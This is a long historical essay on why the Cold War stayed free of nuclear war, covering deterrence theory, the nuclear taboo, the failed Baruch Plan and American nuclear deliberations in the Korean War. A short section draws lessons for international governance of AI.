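# Why the Cold War Stayed Free of Nuclear War: Deterrence, Public Fear, Treaties and the Lessons for AI

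## The absence of nuclear war and three explanations for it

The United States destroyed the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. During their Cold War rivalry, from the late 1940s to 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of far more powerful weapons and made detailed plans to use them. Historians and political scientists still disagree about why neither side did. The three main explanations are deterrence; public fear of the weapons, which strengthened a moral norm against using them; and arms-control treaties. Proposals for governing artificial intelligence now borrow from all three.

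The best-known statement of the puzzle is the economist Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005). Schelling said the "most spectacular event of the past half century" was a nuclear war that never happened. He recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had called thermonuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals, and that nobody seemed to think Snow was exaggerating. Schelling was not sure whether to call the absence of nuclear war an achievement or good fortune.

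| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 1950–1953 | The United States fights North Korea and China without using nuclear weapons |
| October 1962 | The superpowers confront each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba |
| 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ban all but underground nuclear tests |
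| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
| 1987 | The superpowers agree to scrap their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves |

### Three outcomes under one name

Writers use "nuclear restraint" for three separate outcomes: states did not use nuclear weapons in war, nuclear powers did not go to war with one another, and governments limited the testing, number or spread of the weapons. These did not always occur together. States went decades without using nuclear weapons in war even though limits on their number largely failed. The world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 of them at the height of the arms race in the 1980s, according to the political scientist Nina Tannenwald in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). Peace between nuclear powers was not quite complete either, since the Soviet Union and China, both nuclear-armed, skirmished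 on their common border in 1969.

An explanation of one outcome may therefore explain little about another. Schelling made this distinction himself. His examples of non-use, from Korea to the Gulf War of 1991, all involved enemies without nuclear weapons. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union had a different motive for not using them against each other, because each expected retaliation.

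### Deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain, usually through a threat of retaliation. In the nuclear case, a state that sees something to gain by attacking faces an opponent that threatens to fire back with whatever nuclear weapons survive the attack. The state holds back because it thinks the opponent might carry out the threat and that the damage would outweigh the gain. When each side could destroy the other even after being struck first, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction.

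In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz (1981) distinguished deterrence from defence. A defence such as a strong fortification dissuades an attacker because the attack would probably fail, whereas a purely deterrent force offers no protection and works only through the threat of punishment.

A simple condition captures the reasoning. Let q be the chance of retaliation as the attacker judges it, L the loss that retaliation would inflict, and G the gain from an attack that goes unanswered. Counting peace as zero, the attacker holds back when

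q × L > (1 − q) × G

which is the same as q > G / (G + L). Suppose a conquest is worth 100 units and nuclear retaliation would cost 10,000. The threshold is then 100 / 10,100, or about 1%, so even a very doubtful threat is enough. If retaliation would cost only 300, the threshold rises to 25%.

Theorists disagree about which of the condition's two parts, L or q, matters more. Some emphasize L, because nuclear war would be so destructive that hardly any prize justifies even a small risk of it. Waltz held this view, asking, "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" Others emphasize q, the credibility of the threat, because even a terrible threat deters nobody who is sure it is a bluff. Theorists who rely on destructiveness tend to think a modest force is enough if it can survive an attack. Those worried about credibility want smaller weapons and limited options, so that a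 president can threaten something short of national suicide.

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the side that made it, which makes the threat hard to believe, as the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1968) argued in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture. Credibility is hardest to achieve when a state promises to protect its allies. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris", as D'Ambruoso (2023) recalls in *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, and France built its own bomb. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three remedies: a government can reduce its own freedom to back down, change its future payoffs to make backing down worse for it, or manipulate risk.

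Schelling called the last remedy "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader does not have to promise a suicidal response, only to start a confrontation that neither side fully controls. If a chance of catastrophe near 1% is enough to make leaders cautious, a small risk of losing control may be sufficient. But the risk has to be real, so about one in a hundred of the confrontations that leaders enter anyway will end in catastrophe.

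The condition also assumes that the attacker is motivated by gain, but it might instead attack out of fear. Ellsberg (1960) analysed this second case in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He compared three outcomes for the Soviet Union: no war, striking first and being struck first. From these he derived a "critical risk", the probability of an American attack above which the Soviets would prefer to strike first. It equals the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first, both measured against no war.

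Suppose the Soviets would suffer 100 units of harm if they were struck first. If American forces are so exposed that a Soviet first strike would destroy most of them, the Soviets might suffer only 20 units by striking first, so the critical risk is 20% and a confusing radar signal could be dangerous. If most American missiles are in submarines and would survive, the Soviets might suffer 90 units by striking first, and the critical risk rises to 90%. Ellsberg concluded that some additions to an arsenal make deterrence less reliable. For example, exposed American missiles in Europe would do little to punish a Soviet surprise attack, but they would make an American first strike more damaging and so give the Soviets more reason to fear one.

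### Public fear and the norm against use

Public fear takes more steps to produce restraint. People learn what the weapons do from survivors, news reports, films or radioactive fallout. Their alarm reaches leaders through protest and votes, or leaders share it themselves, and the leaders then reject nuclear options they might otherwise have taken. About 213,000 people had died from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945, according to *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us* (Zielinski, 2025). In 2024 Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of survivors, received the Nobel Peace Prize partly for its members' testimony.

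This heading covers at least four different restraints. A nuclear taboo is a shared belief that using the weapons is wrong whatever the military advantage, so it forbids using a small nuclear weapon at sea as much as bombing a city. A tradition of non-use is weaker, because leaders maintain it for reputation and precedent, and a strong enough interest can override it. President Lyndon Johnson sounded closer to tradition in September 1964, when he spoke of "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use and called breaking that record "a political decision of the highest order". Schelling read this as a claim that the years of non-use had become an investment that a president would hesitate to throw away.

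The norm against killing civilians applies to any weapon. It is compatible with President Dwight Eisenhower's remark in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Electoral pressure can restrain a leader with no moral objection to nuclear use, if that leader expects voters to punish it.

The neutron bomb shows how much these can differ. It was a small weapon designed to kill by radiation, with comparatively little blast, so someone worried only about destroyed cities might have welcomed it. Schelling recalled that its opponents feared it because its limited effects would tempt governments to use it and would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war.

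Tannenwald claims only that non-use cannot be explained without the taboo, not that the taboo explains most of it. Some of the better evidence for the taboo comes from people who disliked it. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained in 1953 that the government must "somehow or other" remove it, which suggests that the restraint was real. His complaint does not show whether his colleagues felt the taboo themselves or were worried about the reaction of allies and voters.

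### Treaties

Arms control consists of agreements between rivals that limit weapons, tests or deployments without ending the rivalry. The argument that it helped prevent nuclear war is that each side builds more weapons than it would like because it suspects the other will do the same, and a verifiable agreement lets both stop. Fewer weapons and fewer nuclear states then leave fewer ways for a war to begin, and regular negotiations may help each side understand the other's intentions.

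A treaty can also merely record restraint that governments have already chosen. To tell the difference, we have to ask what the parties would have done without the treaty, and timing provides some evidence. If a treaty causes restraint, behaviour should change after it takes effect and perhaps change back when it lapses, but if it only records restraint, the change should come earlier. *How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020) traces the groundwork of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to an earlier shift in American policy under Johnson, and notes that both superpowers had strong reasons of their own to keep the bomb from spreading. This suggests that the treaty recorded existing restraint, at least for Washington and Moscow. It may still have changed the behaviour of undecided states.

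Rivals can also restrain themselves without a treaty. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union spent heavily on non-nuclear forces in Europe, although official Soviet doctrine denied that a war there could stay non-nuclear. Schelling considered this tacit bargain the most important East–West arms understanding of the Cold War, with the possible exception of the treaty limiting missile defences. He still valued formal agreements, partly for their symbolism. He thought the best argument for a complete ban on nuclear tests was that ratification by nearly 200 countries would strengthen the revulsion against using nuclear weapons. When a treaty works by strengthening a norm, it is hard to say whether the treaty or the norm explains the restraint.

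### Luck, and the case that the weapons were irrelevant

Luck may be part of why the weapons stayed unused, though all of these explanations assume that something prevented their use. Several near misses (accidents, false alarms or misjudgments that could have led to nuclear use) ended harmlessly for reasons nobody had planned, and even Tannenwald allows that "sheer luck" played some part.

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the great powers would have avoided a third world war even if nobody had invented the bomb. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and few who remembered it wanted another. The United States and the Soviet Union had emerged as the big winners and were broadly content with what they held. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest. Both sides also believed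 that a small war between them could easily grow into a large one.

Mueller particularly emphasised American industry. Even if the Soviet army had overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the United States from mobilising as it had after 1941. Soviet leaders knew the scale of that mobilisation because American wartime aid to them had included 409,526 trucks. Mueller compared nuclear war to a jump from the 50th floor and conventional world war to a jump from the 5th. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone reasonably satisfied with life will avoid both.

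This argument concerns G, the gain from war in the deterrence condition. If a contented power has only 3 units to gain, a conventional loss of 300 already lowers the threshold to about 1%, and nuclear weapons add little. Mueller conceded, however, that they might be useful insurance against another Hitler.

Robert Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), agreed that neither superpower had much to gain from war, but did not accept that conventional war deters as well as nuclear war does. The regimes that started the Second World War perished, but most of their people survived and many later prospered. The Allies ended up better off than if they had submitted. In a conventional war, one side can always hope to win, perhaps quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel in 1967. A nuclear war could ruin both sides within hours, before either could reconsider. Jervis added that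 contented states have often fought each other, because steps that make one feel secure can make the other feel threatened.

I find Jervis's point about quick victory hard to answer.

Mueller's argument holds only if leaders on both sides continued to expect a long war of attrition, but Jervis noted that most American officials believed for years that the Soviets could win in Europe without heavy losses. The argument also covers only war between the great powers. Smaller wars continued throughout the period, and a general distaste for world war does not explain why nuclear states fought them without using nuclear weapons.

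### Where the explanations diverge

Most of the explanations predict no Soviet–American nuclear war between 1962 and 1991. They are easier to tell apart in less typical situations.

The three explanations make different predictions about a war against an enemy that cannot retaliate. If deterrence were the only restraint, a state would use nuclear weapons whenever it expected to benefit. A taboo implies that it would abstain, and the norm against killing civilians implies that its choice would depend on the target. Tannenwald points to the Gulf War, in which Iraq had no nuclear weapons and a small nuclear weapon used against its troops in the desert would have killed few civilians. The United States did not use one. Britain also abstained in the Falklands in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons. A defender of deterrence can answer that the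 victim might have a nuclear-armed patron, or that others could later follow the precedent and use nuclear weapons against the state that set it. Both points are reasonable, though the second is close to explaining restraint by a tradition of non-use.

Non-nuclear states have also attacked nuclear ones, as China did in Korea and Argentina in the Falklands. Tannenwald suggests they may have counted on the taboo against using nuclear weapons to protect them. If so, the taboo and deterrence partly work against each other, because a state's nuclear threats are less credible if everyone expects it not to carry them out.

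Public fear could restrain leaders through electoral pressure or through their own belief that nuclear use is wrong, and secret decisions help distinguish the two. Electoral pressure should not affect a decision that voters will never hear about, but a leader who believes nuclear use is wrong should reject it in private too. A nuclear attack could hardly stay secret, so this test applies mainly to plans, alerts and private discussions. What leaders said to each other in those settings is better evidence than their speeches. Deterrence requires an opponent who can strike back, but it does not depend on the public.

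The superpowers had no major nuclear arms agreement before 1963, so treaties cannot explain why they avoided nuclear war from 1945 to 1963. Treaties better explain changes in the number of weapons and tests, which grew rapidly in that period. If luck was decisive, the records should show outcomes that depended on accidents or on one person's judgment. They should show leaders with little interest in a major war, even one they thought they could win, if Mueller is right.

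### One history and no control group

Historians cannot test explanations for the absence of nuclear war the way medical researchers test a drug, by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons, without protest or without treaties. Gavin points out that scholars with millions of pages of documents still disagree about what caused the First World War. A war that never happened is harder to explain. He concludes that we do not really know why there has never been a thermonuclear war.

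The possible causes also began at about the same time. Waltz had great faith in nuclear deterrence, but he also credited the peace to the division of the world between only two great powers, which made threats and responsibilities easier to judge. That division dates from around the start of the nuclear age. Mueller thought postwar stability was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. If so, removing any single cause would have changed nothing, and the usual test of asking what would have happened without it makes every cause look unimportant.

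The length of the peace also does not show how safe it was. If the risk of nuclear war had been a constant 1% a year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 1991 without one would have been about 63%. At 5% a year, it would still have been about 9%, which is low but not negligible.

Researchers have tried to work around the problem with case studies, expert judgment, formal risk models and, more recently, surveys that test whether the public holds a taboo. None is a "silver bullet", according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Reflections*, a chapter on estimating the likelihood of nuclear use. Case studies can show which considerations leaders weighed at the time, especially in episodes where one of the supposed causes was missing. Between 1945 and 1949, for example, there was no threat of nuclear retaliation because only the United States had the bomb.

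## The American monopoly and the failed plan for international control, 1945 to 1949

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Until then, the United States could attack the Soviet Union without risking nuclear retaliation, and several prominent people urged President Harry Truman's government to do so. Truman did not attack, which suggests that fear of nuclear retaliation is not the only reason states hold back. His government also offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the offer.

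### A monopoly with few bombs

The American arsenal was much smaller than its reputation suggested. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, put it at about 7 bombs at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949. In January 1946 military planners picked 17 Soviet cities as targets and calculated that they needed 196 bombs, half of them as a reserve. The military kept the actual size of the arsenal secret even from these planners. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few bombs there were.

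A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay all argued for using force before the Soviet Union had the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to destroy Soviet atomic plants with atomic bombs unless Moscow accepted international control. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, though known for his pacifism, also wanted the United States to threaten war. One audience member remembered him going further and calling for a nuclear attack, because he thought the superpowers were bound to fight eventually and the war would be far worse once both had the bomb.

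Much of Truman's administration rejected the idea that war was inevitable. Officials thought that diplomacy, alliances and economic aid to Europe could contain Soviet expansion, and military leaders generally believed that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a fight. They also thought they had plenty of time before the Soviets built a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, usually said it would take the Soviets twenty years. Voters were tired of war and wanted the troops home, and some policymakers felt that an unprovoked attack would betray American principles.

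A preventive strike might not have worked. The Soviet atomic facilities were widely scattered, and American planners had so little intelligence that they struggled to choose targets. The Soviet army still had about 175 divisions after it demobilised. The Western powers had 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in Western Europe, not counting Britain. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that even a limited strike would probably have led to a general war, in which Soviet forces would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They roughly estimate that millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or more people in allied countries, and tens of thousands of American troops would have died.

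Western Europe was therefore a kind of hostage, and the Soviet threat to overrun it worked as a non-nuclear deterrent. Losing Europe would have been a smaller loss than a nuclear war, but the threat was much easier to believe. Even if that loss were only three times as large as the gain from a successful strike, a chance of retaliation above 25% would be enough to deter, and American planners had good reason to put the chance well above that. This supports Mueller's view that the prospect of a large conventional war was enough to deter the great powers, at least while neither could expect to win one quickly.

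The timing of the calls for preventive war is harder to reconcile with nuclear deterrence. If Soviet bombs had deterred Americans from attacking, interest in preventive war should have peaked before the first Soviet test in August 1949 and fallen afterwards. Zaidi and Dafoe find that public support for it grew appreciably only after 1950. In February 1950, *Newsweek* reported that members of Congress were starting to speculate about an idea they had previously treated as almost forbidden. Americans became more interested in striking first when they had more to fear from waiting, a motive Ellsberg analysed in his work on first strikes.

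### From Bohr's appeals to the Acheson–Lilienthal report

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr began pressing for international control more than a year before Hiroshima. He met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiations before an arms race began. Bohr wanted a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing weapons. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill considered Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

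Official interest in international control grew after the war. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, proposed a plan in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then accept inspections, and only at the end would the United States convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up the next month.

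The State Department official Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal then led the committee that prepared the American position. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, did most of the drafting. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, finished in March 1946, started from the view that inspection alone would not be enough. The same plants can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government meant to do with plants it was allowed to own.

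Oppenheimer and his colleagues proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, refine the ore and run every facility that could produce material for weapons. States could still run research laboratories and power stations under licence. A government that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the agreement, whatever it said the uranium was for, so nobody would have to guess its intentions. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would start far ahead.

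The plan relied on two technical assumptions that proved wrong. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that it could generate power but not explode. Other scientists soon criticised this as impractical. The planners also thought uranium was rare enough to control, but by the 1950s prospectors had found that it was much more abundant (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Even if both governments had signed in 1946, the agreement might have begun to fail within a decade.

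### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the new commission, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. Under the plan he presented on 14 June 1946, violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would lose their veto on atomic matters, so none of them could block a penalty. Baruch left most mining to private companies and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step.

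Public debate focused on the veto, although it mattered little in practice. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, cooperation would collapse and the other powers could respond as they liked, regardless of the Security Council's rules.

The order of the steps was more important. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, said the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to disclose this information before the United States decided whether to continue. The United States could then have withdrawn with its bombs, factories and bombers intact, knowing much more about its rival.

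Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Since only the United States had bombs to destroy, it would have disarmed first, without a reliable way to detect the secret Soviet programme that was already under way.

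Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the next six months as a debate in which neither side moved. Soviet cables show one small exception, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November Stalin let his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, propose permanent international inspection bodies, though within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Molotov had suggested this because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving out control.

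At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so it went no further.

### Why the plan failed

Many critics blame the plan's terms for its failure. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs during most of the transition, and a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, expected any international authority to be American in practice. The survey of resources also posed a military danger, because international inspectors would have located the Soviet atomic plants that American planners could not find themselves. Some Americans were openly discussing preventive war, so Soviet leaders had good reason to worry about this.

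Others think Stalin would have rejected any plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Holloway thinks the Soviet proposals made sense even if Stalin had no hope of agreement, because a coherent alternative could keep the United States from benefiting politically from its monopoly.

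The Carnegie Endowment (2005) combines these explanations, saying that Stalin was close to having his own bomb and would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty that might also lock in an American advantage. This somewhat overstates how close he was, since the first Soviet test was still more than two and a half years away.

Stalin decided to build the bomb before Baruch presented his terms, which favours the view that he would have refused any deal. But nobody tested that view by offering him a better one. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to further concessions, and by mid-1946 the Truman administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Gromyko recalled that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Americans still had to ask why they had failed, even though Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the answer.

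The military balance made a fair bargain difficult even for negotiators who wanted one. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, the United States would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls while Soviet troops were in Europe and American forces were going home. The Soviet Union could not accept thorough inspection without exposing itself to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any system could have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its survival.

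### Public fear after Hiroshima

Public fear had some influence on policy. By the end of 1945 atomic scientists had formed campaign groups, and about thirty scientists went to Washington that autumn to lobby politicians and speak to the press. Domestic pressure helped push Truman to commit to international control in principle before his secretary of state had sought anything from Moscow in return.

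But the public did not share all the scientists' views. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, even though 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. In October 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported control through the Security Council. Americans feared the Soviet Union as well as the bomb, and support for international control fell sharply when news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, a month before Oppenheimer and his colleagues finished their report.

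John Hersey's "Hiroshima", the most famous account of what the bomb did to people, came too late to affect the plan. It followed six survivors through the bombing and its aftermath, and filled the entire *New Yorker* issue of 31 August 1946, ten weeks after Gromyko made his counter-proposal. The article may have helped build the later norm against nuclear use, but there was little sign of a taboo yet. In a 1947 poll, most Americans were willing to start an atomic war.

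Officials nevertheless worried, as Dulles would a few years later, that public fear would limit their options. A 1948 policy paper on atomic warfare avoided the question of first use so as not to upset public opinion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, warned that it was dangerous to impress the horrors of future war on Americans while people in "police" states knew nothing of them.

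### What researchers infer for AI

The Baruch Plan now comes up in debates about AI. Rufo Guerreschi leads a coalition that wants a treaty between the United States and China modelled on it, and Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history of the plan partly to learn how governments might control AI.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a shock can make radical proposals politically possible for a short time. Within a year of Hiroshima, for example, the United States had officially offered, under conditions, to give up its most powerful weapon. Besides the bomb, they credit the recent world war, the creation of new international institutions and the prestige of the scientists. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the weapons from spreading. Governments took more than a decade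 to create the first international nuclear authority, and it was far weaker than the one Oppenheimer had wanted. An AI disaster might likewise produce bold plans that nobody adopts.

The evidence is better for their claim that secrecy damages deliberation. In 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years, and they were wrong by about one year. Groves was wrong by about sixteen years, but he could win arguments by citing secrets his opponents had not seen, and secrecy rules kept Bush and Conant from fully challenging him. Truman believed Groves. Even the military did not know how many atomic bombs it had, as its 1946 war plan shows.

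Openness might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves think better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough. Openness also had drawbacks. The official American history of the bomb project, published in August 1945, helped Soviet scientists, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. More accurate intelligence might also have strengthened the case for preventive war by showing how soon the American monopoly would end.

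In the RAND study *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) draw a different lesson from the plan's failure. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, they argue that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The Soviet objections fit this argument but don't prove it, because Stalin might have refused a fair plan too. The American response to Gromyko suggests a broader lesson. The United States rejected his plan, which would have erased its lead, because it would have been vulnerable before it could verify Soviet compliance. Each government refused to take the first risk, so an AI agreement would need to protect both the leading country and the one behind at every stage, not just remove the leader's advantage.

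### What held the United States back

Soviet nuclear retaliation played no part in American restraint before August 1949. Conventional deterrence explains more, since an American attack would have put Western Europe at risk from Soviet forces. This does not show what the United States would have done with a larger arsenal and a weaker opponent. American forces also fought no major war in these years, so Truman did not have to decide whether to use the bomb in one.

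Public opinion also made a preventive war harder to start, but the evidence suggests that people were weary of war in general more than horrified by nuclear weapons. Treaties explain none of the restraint, because the only serious attempt at one failed and both countries kept working on nuclear weapons. Luck also played a part. Groves's bad estimate reassured the people most likely to demand an attack, and by the time they learned he was wrong, the Soviet Union had tested its bomb.

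## The Korean War, 1950 to 1953

The Korean War is the main historical test of the nuclear taboo because the United States lost ground to an enemy that had no atomic bomb and still chose not to use its own. North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and an American-led United Nations force drove the invaders back almost to the Chinese border. In late November China launched a major attack. General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, said he faced an "entirely new war" against 200,000 enemy troops, and his army began a long retreat.

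China did not test a nuclear bomb until 1964, but its ally the Soviet Union already had one. Tannenwald treats roughly the first ten years of the nuclear age, including the Korean War, as a time when the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. American records only partly support this view.

### Truman's remark and Attlee's visit

On 30 November 1950 a reporter asked Truman whether the steps he might take against China included the atomic bomb. According to the transcript from the Truman Library (1950), he answered that they included "every weapon that we have" and that his government had always actively considered using the bomb. He did not want to use it, he said, because it killed innocent men, women and children. He also said that the commander in the field would have charge of the weapons, which sounded as if MacArthur could decide for himself whether to use them. The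 White House explained later that day that only the president could authorise the bomb's use and that Truman had not done so.

The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Canadian officials were worried too. In the Department of External Affairs' *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* (1950), they contrasted the public's anxiety about the bomb with the military view of it as "just another weapon". They feared that using it in Korea would threaten the Atlantic alliance and waste the West's most powerful weapon in a place of secondary importance.

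On 7 December Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. According to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950), Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, and Truman said no, because writing down a man's word did not make it any better.

Truman's government wanted allied support but would not give an ally a veto, and his advisers undid the promise the next day. Robert Lovett, the deputy secretary of defence, reminded Truman that a wartime agreement had required British consent and that senior senators had pressed to end it. The final communiqué mentioned only Truman's wish to keep Attlee informed. American officials later persuaded the British to delete the promise from the minutes the two governments exchanged, though the British kept it in their own copy.

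The Joint Chiefs of Staff were cautious partly for military reasons. They thought the atomic stockpile was too small to use in Asia when Europe might need it, and they saw few useful targets in Korea. They also worried that the Soviet Union would fear the bomb less if it failed to stop the Chinese. But their advice at the end of November also cited world opinion and the risk of a wider war. Earlier that month, a State Department official had warned that foreigners saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", so using it would hurt the United States politically even if it did no more damage than ordinary bombing.

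Truman also had personal objections to using the bomb. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traces them to his experience of bombing Japan. The day after Nagasaki he halted further atomic attacks, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". He said much the same in private as in public, which is good evidence that conscience affected his decisions. But he mainly objected to killing civilians, an objection that would not rule out using the bomb against an army.

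### Moving bombs to the Pacific

Truman moved closer to using atomic weapons in the spring of 1951. In April he transferred nine complete bombs from civilian to military custody and sent them to Guam. General Matthew Ridgway, who replaced MacArthur that month, received authority to retaliate with atomic weapons if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea, but China never did. According to the National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952), the United States had also stationed bomb components without nuclear cores overseas, but the military had no authority to use them.

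Military analysts meanwhile examined whether Korea really lacked targets. *Tactical Employment of Atomic Weapons* (1951), a Johns Hopkins study for MacArthur by Rumbaugh, Green and colleagues, concluded that either side could have used an atomic bomb with decisive results on several occasions. One example was a Chinese army thought to be camped around the village of Taechon on 25 November 1950, just as China's offensive began. The study recommended better intelligence procedures so that commanders would learn of such targets in time. This suggests that targets existed but were hard to find before they moved.

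### Eisenhower and the "false distinction"

When Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the front had barely moved for well over a year. Negotiators had agreed on almost everything except whether to send home prisoners who did not want to go. According to the National Security Council's *Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea* (1953), the standing rule allowed the use of atomic weapons only with the president's approval and only if American forces would otherwise face "a military disaster".

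According to the National Security Council's minutes for 11 February 1953, Eisenhower suggested using small atomic weapons on the area around Kaesong, a protected zone of about 28 square miles set aside for the armistice talks. The American commander said the zone was full of enemy troops. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unwise even to mention atomic weapons to the allies yet.

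Dulles complained at the same meeting that the Soviet Union had succeeded in putting atomic weapons in a special category, and he wanted to break down this "false distinction". Soviet policy had encouraged the distinction. In 1950 some 500 million people had signed the Stockholm appeal, a petition to ban the bomb started by a communist-led peace organisation. Tannenwald points out that the petition served Soviet interests but also had great popular appeal.

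The National Security Council's minutes for 31 March 1953 show Eisenhower and Dulles agreeing that they had to destroy the taboo on using atomic weapons, but Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb "in the present state of world opinion". By the council's meeting of 6 May, Eisenhower was convinced that they had to consider the bomb "as simply another weapon in our arsenal". He asked whether four North Korean airfields might be a good place to test its effectiveness, but Bradley doubted that they would be.

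At the National Security Council meeting on 13 May 1953, General John Hull, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, warned that Korea had no good strategic targets for atomic weapons and that they would be effective only if used in considerable numbers. Eisenhower was not fully persuaded. He thought they might still be cheaper to use against Chinese dugouts than conventional ammunition shipped across the Pacific.

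A week later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff presented their preferred plan in *Courses of Action in Connection with the Situation in Korea*. If the armistice talks failed and the government decided to seek a military victory, they recommended attacking China and Manchuria by air and sea while advancing in Korea. They wanted to use atomic bombs extensively and by surprise, because a piecemeal attack might fail. According to the National Security Council's minutes for 20 May 1953, the council adopted the plan as "a general guide", and Eisenhower asked what it would take to be ready by May 1954. His "one great anxiety" was that the Soviet air force might attack Japan's almost defenceless cities.

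### Opinion, targets or retaliation

Tannenwald argues that a taboo against using nuclear weapons was beginning to emerge during the Korean War. Some officials had moral doubts, but the taboo restrained leaders mostly because they expected others to condemn them for using the bomb. Dulles's admission on 31 March is the best evidence for this view, because he disliked the restraint yet attributed it to world opinion rather than to Soviet retaliation or a lack of targets.

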